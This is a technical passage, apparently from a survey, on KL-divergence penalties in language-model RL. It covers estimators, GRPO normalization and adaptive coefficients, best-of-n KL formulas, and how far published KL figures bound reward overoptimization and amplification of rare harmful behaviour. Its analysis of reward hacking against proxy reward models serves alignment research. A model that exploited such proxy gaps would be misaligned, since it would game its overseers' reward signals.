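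However, accuracy doesn't measure how well a penalty controls divergence. The same β gives penalties of different strength depending on the placement, and higher values of β generally lowered accuracy, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from strength rather than bias. In a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty worked best. Shah and colleagues measured divergence at several checkpoints of the Qwen runs using KL(ref‖π), which was lower with k3 in the loss. Using k3 in the loss reduces that quantity directly, and a lower KL(ref‖π) doesn't establish which policy had the lower KL(π‖ref).

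k1 in the reward is also not safe with every training method. Shah's runs subtracted a baseline from each reward but did not divide by the spread of rewards within a group, as standard GRPO does. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, put the KL penalty in the reward before this division, and training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried.

Normalizing rewards within a group after applying the KL penalty can cancel the penalty's coefficient, β. Suppose four responses to a prompt are all correct and their log-ratios are 8, 9, 11 and 12 nats. Their penalized rewards differ only because of KL, by amounts proportional to β. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 for any positive β, so a coefficient of 0.0001 has the same effect on this prompt as a coefficient of 1.

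### DeepSeek's correction and the missing future terms

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps k3 in the loss but multiplies it by the importance weight

w = π(token | prefix) / π_old(token | prefix)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, had already pointed out that GRPO omits this weight and proposed the same correction.

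Besides correcting for text from an older policy, the weight corrects the gradient, even when the two policies are identical. In that case w equals 1, but its derivative is ∇log π, so differentiating w · k3 produces both parts of the gradient:

∇(w · k3) = w · (k3 + 1 − r) · ∇log π = w · log(π/ref) · ∇log π

The r terms cancel, leaving the log-ratio as the coefficient. This removes the instability that DeepSeek-AI describes, in which k3 gives huge weights to tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. For a token whose probability under the policy is a thousandth of its probability under the reference, the coefficient changes from −999 to −6.9 (before multiplying by w).

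The correction works only if the software also differentiates the importance weight. Zhang and Ba instead freeze the weight, so that it corrects only for old samples, and fix the gradient separately by multiplying k3 by a second factor that always equals 1 but has the derivative ∇log π. Code that freezes the weight and omits the second factor would log the same KL estimate as DeepSeek's formula but still pull the policy toward the optimum for KL(ref‖π).

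DeepSeek's formula corrects each token separately, so it leaves out the effect on later tokens. Yao and colleagues stress that importance weighting can't restore this effect, because it is missing even when the samples come from the current policy. Their method first computes GRPO's normalized reward, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end, as in the full-sequence gradient. This requires about ten extra lines of code and no additional passes through the model.

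The full gradient follows the stated objective more closely than k3 in the loss, but it doesn't always produce a better model. Both were tested on mathematics benchmarks, where a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 63.9% of AIME 2024 problems when trained with the full gradient, against 51.3% with k3 in the loss and 53.1% with no penalty. On Qwen3-4B, k3 in the loss did better, with 46.5% against 41.1%.

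Yao and colleagues also report that their method kept the policy closer to the reference, based on a metric they call PPO-KL. If this is verl's `actor/ppo_kl`, the result shows smaller updates rather than a smaller KL from the reference.

### The case for k3 in the loss

Training with k3 in the loss was stable in all of the main experiments by Shah and colleagues. The penalty also helped in runs where the generator lagged several updates behind the trainer, which were unstable without one. It pulls the policy toward the reference, and the two-outcome table shows that the pull is nearly correct at small divergences.

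Zhang and Ba go further and argue that token-level penalties suit reasoning models better than the full-sequence gradient. The full gradient attributes to each token all the divergence that follows it, which can span thousands of tokens, and they find that this doesn't help when rewards are reliable. In their search-engine experiments, WARP, a method that uses the full-sequence gradient, averaged 10.6% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. These experiments compare two complete training methods, so the gradient may account for only part of the gap.

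Penalizing KL(ref‖π) may even work better than penalizing KL(π‖ref). In the same experiments, Zhang and Ba reached 42.3% with their top-k version of KL(ref‖π) and 36.4% with KL(π‖ref). Adding a term that encourages varied output raised the KL(π‖ref) result to 42.5%. But Yao and colleagues found that KL(π‖ref) worked better for mathematics on Qwen3-1.7B.

These are good reasons to use k3 in the loss when training a capable model, but they don't establish the limit on KL(π‖ref) that a budget argument needs. Even at the exact optimum of a stable penalty, one policy in the table above raised the probability of a behavior from one in a million to 90%.

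### Adjusting β to reach a target

Instead of fixing β, a developer can choose a target KL and let the code adjust β during training. OpenAI used a controller of this kind in its 2019 work on training from human preferences. After each batch, it updates the coefficient by

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

where e is (measured KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. β rises when the measured KL is above the target and falls when it is below. It can change by at most 2% per batch, so a tenfold increase takes at least 117 batches.

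A controller can compensate for a penalty that is too weak. In the one-in-a-million example, k3 in the loss would hold the policy at the intended 0.19 nats if β were 0.98 instead of 0.1, and a controller that measured the KL accurately could find that value. But a controller can't help if raising β doesn't move the policy toward the reference model. With k1 in the loss, raising β only adds noise, so the controller could keep raising it without lowering the KL. With k3 in the reward, a larger β can push the policy farther from the reference.

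Even with a correct gradient, the controller acts on the measured KL, not the true KL. When it settles, the measured KL equals the target, so any measurement error moves the policy's true divergence away from the target. The table shows this effect for the errors from the earlier sections.

| What the controller measures | Target | Where the KL from the reference settles |
|---|---|---|
| k1 over 1,000 tokens, with an FP8 generator | 10 nats | 30 nats |
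| k1 over 1,000 tokens, with truncation that keeps 0.9 of the probability | 10 nats | 115 nats |
| Per-token KL, while responses grow from 500 to 8,000 tokens | 0.01 nats | Rises from 5 to 80 nats |
| KL from a reference replaced after each of ten stages | 0.5 nats | Up to 50 nats from the starting model, in the normal example |

The first two rows give the KL of the text that the generator actually produces, measured from the unrestricted reference.

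Limiting e can also turn a noisy measurement into a biased one. In the earlier example with a true KL of 10.04 nats, k3 gave about 0.05 in roughly 90% of batches and very high values in most of the rest. With a target of 1 nat, the controller would lower β by 2% after each low batch and raise it by at most 2% after a high one, however extreme the value. β would therefore keep falling even though the true KL was about ten times the target.

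### What a stated β says about the final divergence

Under ideal conditions, β does imply an upper limit on KL. If the trained policy scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, its average reward minus β times its KL is at least μ, the reference's average reward. Rearranging gives

KL(π‖ref) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β

For a pass-or-fail reward, the gain is at most 1, so the KL is at most 1/β. This limit is 10 nats at β = 0.1, 25 nats at the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath* and 1,000 nats at the 0.001 used for DeepSeek-R1. The square-root bound rules something out only if the KL is below 2 nats, which this limit guarantees only when β is above 0.5.

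The limit holds only if the objective penalizes the sequence-level KL(π‖ref). The k3 example at one in a million exceeds it. The gain is 0.9, so the limit at β = 0.1 would be 9 nats, but the policy is 12.1 nats from the reference. *DeepSeekMath* and DeepSeek-R1 also use k3 in the loss, so the loose limits of 25 and 1,000 nats don't strictly apply to them.

β also has no fixed meaning without the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. GRPO changes the scale from prompt to prompt when it divides by the standard deviation within each group. For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, Yao and colleagues show that this multiplies the reward's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate. With the penalty in the loss, this is equivalent to using a coefficient of β√(p(1 − p)). The effective coefficient is half the stated one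 at a success rate of 50% and a tenth of it at 1%, so the penalty is relatively weakest on prompts where success is rare. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group's mean without dividing, which avoids this effect. But DeepSeek-AI also finds that some domains, such as mathematics, can benefit from a weak penalty or none, so one coefficient may not describe a whole run.

As the previous section showed, replacing the reference k times is equivalent, at the optimum, to training once with β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirmed this in experiments for the reward model's score, but found that the true reward was significantly higher with replaced references than with a lower β. Two runs with equivalent coefficients and similar reward model scores can therefore differ in true reward.

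Nor does β set a lower limit on the divergence. A run can end long before the policy reaches its optimum, and the number of training steps may then determine the KL more than the coefficient does. (The next section covers evidence that a penalty acts much like stopping early.)

The label "KL-regularized" is even less informative. It covers k1 in the loss, which on average exerts no pull toward the reference model, k3 in the loss, which penalizes the KL with its arguments reversed, and k1 in the reward, which can follow the intended gradient. To work out the pull, a reader needs to know β, the estimator, where it is placed, how rewards are normalized and the reference schedule. Even with all of these, the final KL has to be measured. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trains models with a range of coefficients and plots each model's reward against its KL from the supervised starting model,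 measured on held-out prompts at the end of training.

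## Can KL figures for best-of-n and reinforcement learning be compared?

Researchers often compare alignment methods by plotting reward against KL from the reference model. A standard baseline in these plots is best-of-n, which needs no training. The developer draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This procedure also defines a policy, since each response has some probability of being kept. Researchers usually calculate its KL with the formula log n − (n−1)/n, but they estimate a trained policy's KL from samples.

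### Where the formula comes from

Each possible response has a position u between 0 and 1 in the ranking by reward, equal to the probability that a reference sample scores no higher. If no response ever repeats and no two have the same reward, the position of a reference sample is uniformly distributed.

Best-of-n keeps the highest of n such positions. The highest is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The reference's density is 1 everywhere, so the log-ratio at position u is log n + (n−1)·log u. Under best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, which gives

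KL(π‖ref) = log n − (n−1)/n

The log-ratio is highest at u = 1, where it equals log n. Best-of-n therefore never makes a response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference.

The next table is for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. Its last column gives the minimum KL any policy would need for the same gain, found by solving the σ√(2K) bound for K.

| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Average gain in reward | Least KL for that gain (nats) |
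|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54σ | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 5.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27σ | 9.1 |

Best-of-n is thus close to the best possible trade-off for such rewards. Even a perfect training method could match best-of-1,000 with a KL only about 0.7 nats lower.

### Why it is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. Real responses can repeat, so each one occupies an interval of positions as wide as its probability. The formula gives the KL between distributions over positions. Since a position determines the response, the KL over responses is no larger, by the data-processing inequality. Mroueh uses this argument to extend the bound to rewards that give several responses the same score.

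In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the reference model produces two outcomes with equal probability, and one of them has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse outcome only if all n samples are that outcome, which has probability 1/2ⁿ.

| n | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.403 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 5.909 |
| 60,000 | 0.693 | 10.002 |

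The true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, because a policy can at most return the better outcome every time. In general, if the highest-scoring response has probability ε under the reference, the KL levels off at log(1/ε) once n is much larger than 1/ε, while the formula keeps growing with n.

The gap is small when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two reference samples are identical. If one pair in 1,000 matches, the formula is at most 0.024 nats too high at n = 4. At n = 1,000, the bound is below 0.1 nats only if fewer than one pair in 20 million matches. The formula can be accurate even when this condition isn't met. In their tests with equally likely responses, it stayed accurate until n approached the number of possible responses.

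The formula overstates KL most clearly for short factual answers. With Gemma 2 9B answering "What is the capital of France?", it already overstated the KL at about n = 20. For example, if a model gives its highest-scoring answer 90% of the time, the true KL at n = 20 is 0.105 nats, but the formula gives 2.05. The team picked its prompts to show the effect. One test also used the reference model's own log-likelihood as the reward, which favors a large gap because the most common response wins. Rewarding short responses instead produced similar results.

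Fine-tuned models may be especially likely to repeat responses. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor of Llama models, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Alignment training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. A branching factor of 1.2 sustained for 20 tokens gives about 38 equally likely responses, so best-of-1,000 would draw each about 26 times. Over 200 tokens, the same branching factor gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ responses, so repeats would be rare.

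Tied rewards cause the same error even when no text repeats. Suppose the reward is pass or fail and the reference passes 20% of the time. Best-of-n then chooses arbitrarily among the passing responses, so its KL can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats. At n = 16 the true KL is 1.44 nats and the formula gives 1.84. At n = 1,000 the true KL is 1.61 nats and the formula gives 5.91.

### Better figures for best-of-n

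Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for repeats. The developer runs best-of-n, looks up the winning response's probability ε under the reference, and computes

(1−q)·[log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + q·log(q/ε)

where q = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ is the probability that a response this common appears at least once in n draws. The calculation treats the winner as the top-ranked response and everything below it as never repeating. For very rare winners it reduces to the original formula, and for common ones it approaches log(1/ε). In the two-outcome example at n = 10, it gives 0.687 nats against a true value of 0.685.

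The developer averages the estimate over several runs of best-of-n. The estimate never exceeds the value given by the original formula. The team conjectures that its average is never below the true KL, and tens of thousands of random tests support this, but there is no proof. The estimator also assumes that different responses have different rewards, which is false in the pass-or-fail example. When the responses in that example are long, each one is rare, so the estimator would return almost the same inflated value as the formula.

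Grouping responses by score handles both repeats and ties. The developer draws a pool from the reference that is much larger than n and finds the interval of positions, from a to b, that each distinct score occupies. Best-of-n returns that score with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, and the reference with probability b − a. If ties are broken without regard to content, the KL is the sum over scores of

(bⁿ − aⁿ) · log( (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a) )

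Variants of best-of-n need different formulas. In blockwise best-of-n, the developer generates n candidates for each block of tokens, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues bound the KL by the best-of-n formula's value times the average number of blocks. Choosing among four candidates for each of ten blocks can produce a KL of up to 6.4 nats, more than a single choice among 1,000 complete responses. Applying the formula once would give 0.64 nats, which could understate how far the model has moved from the reference.

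Another variant keeps sampling until a response reaches a fixed score. If a response from the reference model reaches that score with probability w, the KL is log(1/w). When this takes an average of 1,000 draws per response, w is 1/1,000 and the KL is 6.9 nats, one nat more than for best-of-1,000.

### The original overoptimization curves

The best-known plots of reward against KL come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They studied how far a policy can optimize a proxy before the true objective suffers. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies with best-of-n or PPO,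 and scored the results with the gold model.

As KL increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their summarization models. The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. Reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Because d was calculated from n with the analytic formula, this success is evidence about how reward depends on n, whether or not the KL values were exact.

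One question from the paper shows what overoptimization looks like: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. (Individual questions don't follow the average curves closely.)

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize the proxy reward. The paper's explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy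 reward, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward.

Most of the runs had no KL penalty. When the team added one and varied its strength, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy reached. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would. It increased the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

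### An analytic bound and a sample estimate on one axis

On a combined plot, the KL values for best-of-n are upper bounds that depend only on n, while those for reinforcement learning are estimates from sampled responses. Later work, such as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), also calculates KL for best-of-n from a formula in n and compares it with PPO.

Reinforcement learning appears to need more KL than best-of-n, and this can't be explained by the best-of-n formula being an upper bound. If the formula overstates the KL, the best-of-n points belong farther to the left on the plot, and the true difference between the methods is larger than it appears. For example, if duplicate responses make the true KL of best-of-1,000 3 nats instead of 5.9, its position on a square-root axis moves from 2.4 to 1.7, while the trained policies stay where they are.

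Errors in the trained policy's KL could explain part of the difference only if they made the estimate too high. Ordinary sampling noise is too small to explain much of it (about 5% on the square-root axis for a few hundred responses at 10 nats), and correcting for truncated sampling or mismatched software would widen the difference. Using k2 at a large divergence, or scoring text after the end of the response, could exaggerate the difference considerably, so a careful comparison should state which estimator was used and which text was scored.

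Newer evidence suggests that the inefficiency is real. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward that any policy can reach at each KL. Their result follows from the best policy under the penalized objective, whose log-ratio is r(y)/β minus a constant. Averaging this under the policy, averaging it under the reference and subtracting gives

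gain in average reward = β · ( KL(π‖ref) + KL(ref‖π) )

Rewriting the gain in terms of only reference samples and their rewards makes it possible to estimate the limit before any training. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization fell well short of it.

In theory, too, best-of-n comes close to the limit. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) showed that best-of-n approaches the ideal KL-constrained policy as responses get longer, in a simple model where tokens are independent and their rewards add up. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the result to tokens that depend on a limited number of earlier ones. They prove that the KL between best-of-n and the ideal policy, divided by length, goes to zero. The total KL can still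 grow with length, since √m nats over m tokens would satisfy the theorem.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also find that the two policies are identical for a single choice only if the reward has a maximum and its shortfall from that maximum is exponentially distributed. A variant of best-of-n with a random number of draws gets very close under less special conditions. In a numerical check, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the variant's KL was within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy's at the same reward. However, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the known results on how close best-of-n comes to the ideal policy assume bounded rewards.

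### Divergence that does nothing for the reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward and increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. Very small, well-targeted changes can also alter behavior substantially while adding little KL.

The first point follows from the same split that separated answers from transcripts in the section on length, now applied to proxy scores:

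KL over responses = KL over proxy scores + average KL between responses with the same score

The last term is zero for best-of-n because it selects only by score, so responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. A trained policy can also change its phrasing, formatting or choice of examples. If it learns to open every response with a phrase that the reference uses 1% of the time, and the phrase is unrelated to the score, this adds 4.6 nats to the KL without increasing the reward.

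A developer could compare best-of-n and reinforcement learning more fairly by estimating the KL between the policy's and the reference model's distributions of proxy scores. This measures how strongly each method has selected for the proxy. It can't replace the total KL between the models' responses in a safety argument about the proxy's errors, because two responses with the same proxy score can have very different true rewards.

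### Best-of-n and tilting in a recent experiment

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiment with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from the reference model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They then optimized in two ways, without training a policy in either.

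The first was best-of-N, with N up to 8,192. K came from the usual formula, which gives 8.0 nats at the largest N. The second was policy tilting, which imitates the ideal result of KL-penalized training. It gives each response in the pool a weight proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward. The team computed the exact KL between these weights and equal weights.

Repeated responses make the formula's value too high but don't affect the tilting calculation, which gives identical texts identical weights. However, the tilting calculation measures KL on the pool, so its result can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, even if tilting the full reference distribution equally strongly would give a much larger KL.

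The main fits don't depend on either K. For each proxy, the team took the highest gold reward over all the optimization strengths it tried and plotted it against M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the predicted straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-N and 99.1% for tilting. Across the five combinations of proxy size and label noise, the figures ranged from 94.7% to 99.2%, and the two methods never differed by more than one percentage point. A line in log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels and almost as well in the other cases.

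This is good evidence that peak reward depends on the amount of preference data in much the same way for both methods. But both methods reweight the same responses using the same proxy, and theory predicts that they will behave alike, so their agreement can't show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning would match them at the same KL. Aouad and colleagues list tests with actual policy training as future work.

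### What equal KL implies

If two policies have the same true KL from the same reference on the same prompts, the σ√(2K) bound gives both the same limit, whichever method produced them. For best-of-n, the formula is safe to use as K because it never underestimates the true KL.

Policies with equal KL can differ in reward, overoptimization and risk from rare behavior. For example, if the reference model shows some harmful behavior in one of every million responses, best-of-1,000 can show it in at most about one of every 1,000, because no response becomes more than 1,000 times as likely. Another policy with the same KL of 5.9 nats can show it in 48% of responses.

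Heavy-tailed rewards widen this difference. If the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, best-of-1,000 raises the average reward from 2 to about 56, with a KL of 5.9 nats. Kwa and colleagues' result implies that a trained policy with the same KL could have an arbitrarily high average reward.

The formula also holds for each prompt separately, so best-of-1,000 is never more than 5.9 nats from the reference on any prompt. A trained policy's average KL does not limit its KL on individual prompts.

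The direction of the KL also matters. Best-of-n almost never returns responses that the reference gives often but the proxy scores poorly, so its KL(ref‖π) can be very large. Mroueh gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n, which is exact when rewards are continuous and no response repeats. At n = 1,000 that is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for KL(π‖ref). A trained policy with the same KL(π‖ref) might have kept far more of the reference's ordinary behavior.

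## What do published training reports let a reader recover?

Outsiders can rarely repeat a training run, so a KL budget argument about someone else's model depends on what the developers publish. To use a published KL value as a measure of divergence from the reference model, a reader needs to know which model was the reference, how the developers estimated the value, how they averaged it over tokens, how long the responses were, and which prompts and sampling settings they used.

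### Two early reports

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The paper lists the KL coefficient β and the KL from the supervised starting model for each policy trained with PPO. The last column adds the σ√(2K) bound.

| Policy | β | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, early reward model | 0.35 | 1.8 | 1.9σ |
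| 1.3 billion, later reward model | 0.10 | 3.8 | 2.8σ |
| Same | 0.07 | 9.4 | 4.3σ |
| Same | 0.05 | 19.0 | 6.2σ |
| 1.3 billion, final | 0.05 | 18.0 | 6.0σ |
| 6.7 billion, final | 0.05 | 14.0 | 5.3σ |

The list gives no unit, but a reader can work out that the values are in nats per summary, because the training reward subtracts β times the log-ratio for the whole summary, and a companion list for best-of-n uses the whole-response formula log n − (n−1)/n.

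The sampling settings are harder to recover. Human labelers judged summaries written with greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), but PPO needs random samples to explore, so the listed KL probably doesn't describe the policy that the labelers judged. That policy always writes the same summary for a given input, so its KL from the supervised model at a temperature of 1 is minus the log of the probability that the supervised model gives to that summary. If the summary has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the KL is about 28 nats. The best-of-n policies chose among samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7, so their KL values measure divergence from the supervised model at that temperature. The PPO values may measure divergence from a different distribution.

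Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give less detail about a larger project at Anthropic. They trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters, set β to 0.001, and reported a KL typically below 100. They subtracted β times the KL from the score of each complete response, so the KL figure is per response. At 100 nats, the bound allows a gain of 14σ.

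Bai and colleagues suspected that such a weak penalty might be unnecessary, and their formulas support this. At a KL value of 100 nats, the penalty is 0.1 points of preference score. A difference of that size moves the predicted chance that a person prefers one response over another from 50% to 52.5%.

The reference was the model at the start of reinforcement learning. It had already gone through context distillation, in which a model learns to behave as if its prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct. The KL figure therefore doesn't include the changes made by context distillation.

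Both teams set the discount factor to 1, so a late token's penalty counts as much as an early one's. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* notes that the per-token penalties then add up to a penalty on the KL of the whole response. With a discount factor of 0.99 and divergence spread evenly across tokens, the penalty on a 300-token response would include only about a third of its KL.

### Eleven reports against the checklist

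The next table compares these two reports with two recent ones. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) studied how preference tuning changed a 4-billion-parameter model. The entries for *DeepSeek-V3.2* refer to its description of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Detail | Stiennon and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL value | 1.8 to 19.0 | Typically below 100 | Not stated | 0.082 |
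| Estimator | Not stated | Not stated | k3 with an importance weight | Exact next-token KL |
| Unit and averaging | Per response, by inference | Per response, by inference | Mean of per-response means | Nats per token |
| Response length | Under 48 tokens | At most 32 or 128 tokens | Not stated | Not stated |
| Prompts | Reddit posts, selection not stated | Training prompts | Not stated | 160 extraction prompts |
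| Sampling | Not stated for PPO | From the policy, temperature not stated | Top-p with a saved mask | None: fixed correct answers |
| Reference | Supervised model | Context-distilled starting model | Not identified | Supervised model |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives an exact formula for the penalty but no value for β and no measured KL. A reader can learn how training penalized divergence from the reference model, but not how far the policy diverged.

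Research papers that study KL often report more. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a model's internal features as a training signal. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) and *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) propose new reinforcement learning methods. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes. The table lists these four papers and three from earlier sections.

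| Paper | KL information | What a reader has to check or add |
|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | 6.76 nats per response, with standard deviations, on 512 prompts | Whether the prompts and sampling settings match actual use |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | Plots of KL from the supervised model on held-out prompts | Default settings of the TRL library |
| *Features as Rewards* | Exact next-token KL on the policy's own responses, averaged within each response | Totals over whole responses |
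| Hoy and colleagues | KL from the base model on four tasks, in nats | Whether the unit is per token or per response |
| *Beyond Importance Sampling* | About 0.43 and 0.36 from a frozen reference | Unit and response length |
| *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Plots of reward against KL, with more than one choice of reference | KL from the initial model for every run |
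| *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* | Plots of reward against KL, interpolated for the new method | KL from the starting model |

All of these works discuss KL, so they can't show how often training reports leave it out altogether.

*Features as Rewards* comes close to providing a usable K. It compares the full next-token distributions of the trained and base models at each position of responses that the trained model wrote. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator sums these values, but the paper averages them within each response, separately for supported and unsupported factual details. The averages help locate the changes but don't give the total. Summing the same values over each response would have given K for the test prompts.

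*Beyond Importance Sampling* describes KL from the reference as a direct measure of the risk of reward hacking, and reports about 0.43 for PPO and 0.36 for its own method. How far these values limit the gain depends on their unit. If they are in nats per response, the limits are 0.93σ and 0.85σ. If they are in nats per token and responses are 200 tokens long, the totals are 86 and 72 nats per response, and the limits are 13σ and 12σ.

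*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* introduces a method that penalizes divergence from both the starting model and the current policy. Its plots show an interpolated KL for this method rather than KL from the starting model alone. If a policy is 10 nats from the starting model and 0.1 nats from a recent version of itself, an equally weighted average would be 5.05 nats. Plotted beside methods measured only from the starting model, the new method would appear to have about half its actual KL from that model.

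### From 0.082 nats per token to a bound

Yuan's study shows what a full conversion involves. Yuan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on pairs of better and worse answers about company financial filings, in eight runs with different random seeds. On a test task that involved extracting a stock ticker, a section number and a filing date, the average KL from the supervised model rose from 0.022 nats per token at an early checkpoint to 0.082 at the end, which Yuan calls mild policy drift.

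The bound uses total KL, so the per-token value must be multiplied by the number of tokens. For an illustrative 300-token response, the total is 300 × 0.082 = 24.6 nats, and the bound is σ√(2 × 24.6) = 7.0σ. Using 0.082 directly gives 0.40σ, which is 17 times too low.

| Response | Tokens | Total (nats) | Bound | Rarest reference behavior that π can show every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token figure mistaken for K | – | 0.082 | 0.40σ | 9 in 10 |
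| Extraction answer, estimated length | 26 | 2.1 | 2.1σ | 1 in 8 |
| Longest extraction answer allowed | 128 | 10.5 | 4.6σ | 1 in 36,000 |
| Illustrative long answer | 300 | 24.6 | 7.0σ | 1 in 48 billion |

Yuan doesn't give the length of the extraction answers in tokens. The printed example, a record with three short fields, is about 26 tokens if each digit of the date is a separate token. The 300-token row is plausible for this model, since many of the preferred answers in its training data are 190 to 226 words long. But Yuan didn't measure KL on those answers, and their rate could be quite different.

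The choice of length affects the bound much more than the variation between runs does. The eight runs ended between 0.071 and 0.093 nats per token, which gives bounds from 6.5σ to 7.5σ at 300 tokens. Even at 26 tokens, the total is just above 2 nats, and beyond 2 nats the bound no longer limits a pass-or-fail reward.

None of these totals estimates KL(π‖ref), however, because Yuan used teacher forcing. The code fed both models a fixed correct answer and computed the exact KL between their next-token distributions after each prefix, with the policy correctly as the first argument. But the chain rule requires averaging these KLs over prefixes sampled from the policy, and here every prefix came from the fixed answer.

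In the two-token example, the true KL is 0.5415 nats. Teacher forcing would give 0.561 nats if the answer key were AA and 0.368 nats if it were BA. It can therefore overestimate or underestimate the KL, and measuring more carefully on the same text doesn't reduce the error.

For extraction, using fixed answers may cause little error. The trained models extracted the right information for 97% of the prompts, so their own prefixes probably resemble the answer key, although about 9% of outputs gave the section in a different form, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". Numerical precision may matter more. Yuan generated these outputs with the base model's weights compressed to 4 bits but measured KL with 16-bit weights. On the training pairs, the difference in log-ratio between preferred and rejected answers was 2.4 times as large with the 4-bit weights as with the 16-bit weights. The KL of the model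 that produced the outputs could therefore differ considerably from 0.082.

The extraction figure is also a poor guide to the model's other tasks. Yuan cautions that drift may be larger on the task of sorting queries into five categories, where accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. The log-ratio of the correct labels on that task averaged −1.47 nats per token, compared with −0.15 for correct extraction answers. If the reference gives a correct four-token label a probability of 0.9, and the policy's log-ratio on each token is −1.47, then the policy gives that label a probability of 0.0025. By the data-processing inequality, the policy's KL from the reference on that prompt is at least about 2.3 nats, more than the estimated total for an extraction answer six times as long as the label.

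### What a figure can do without being K

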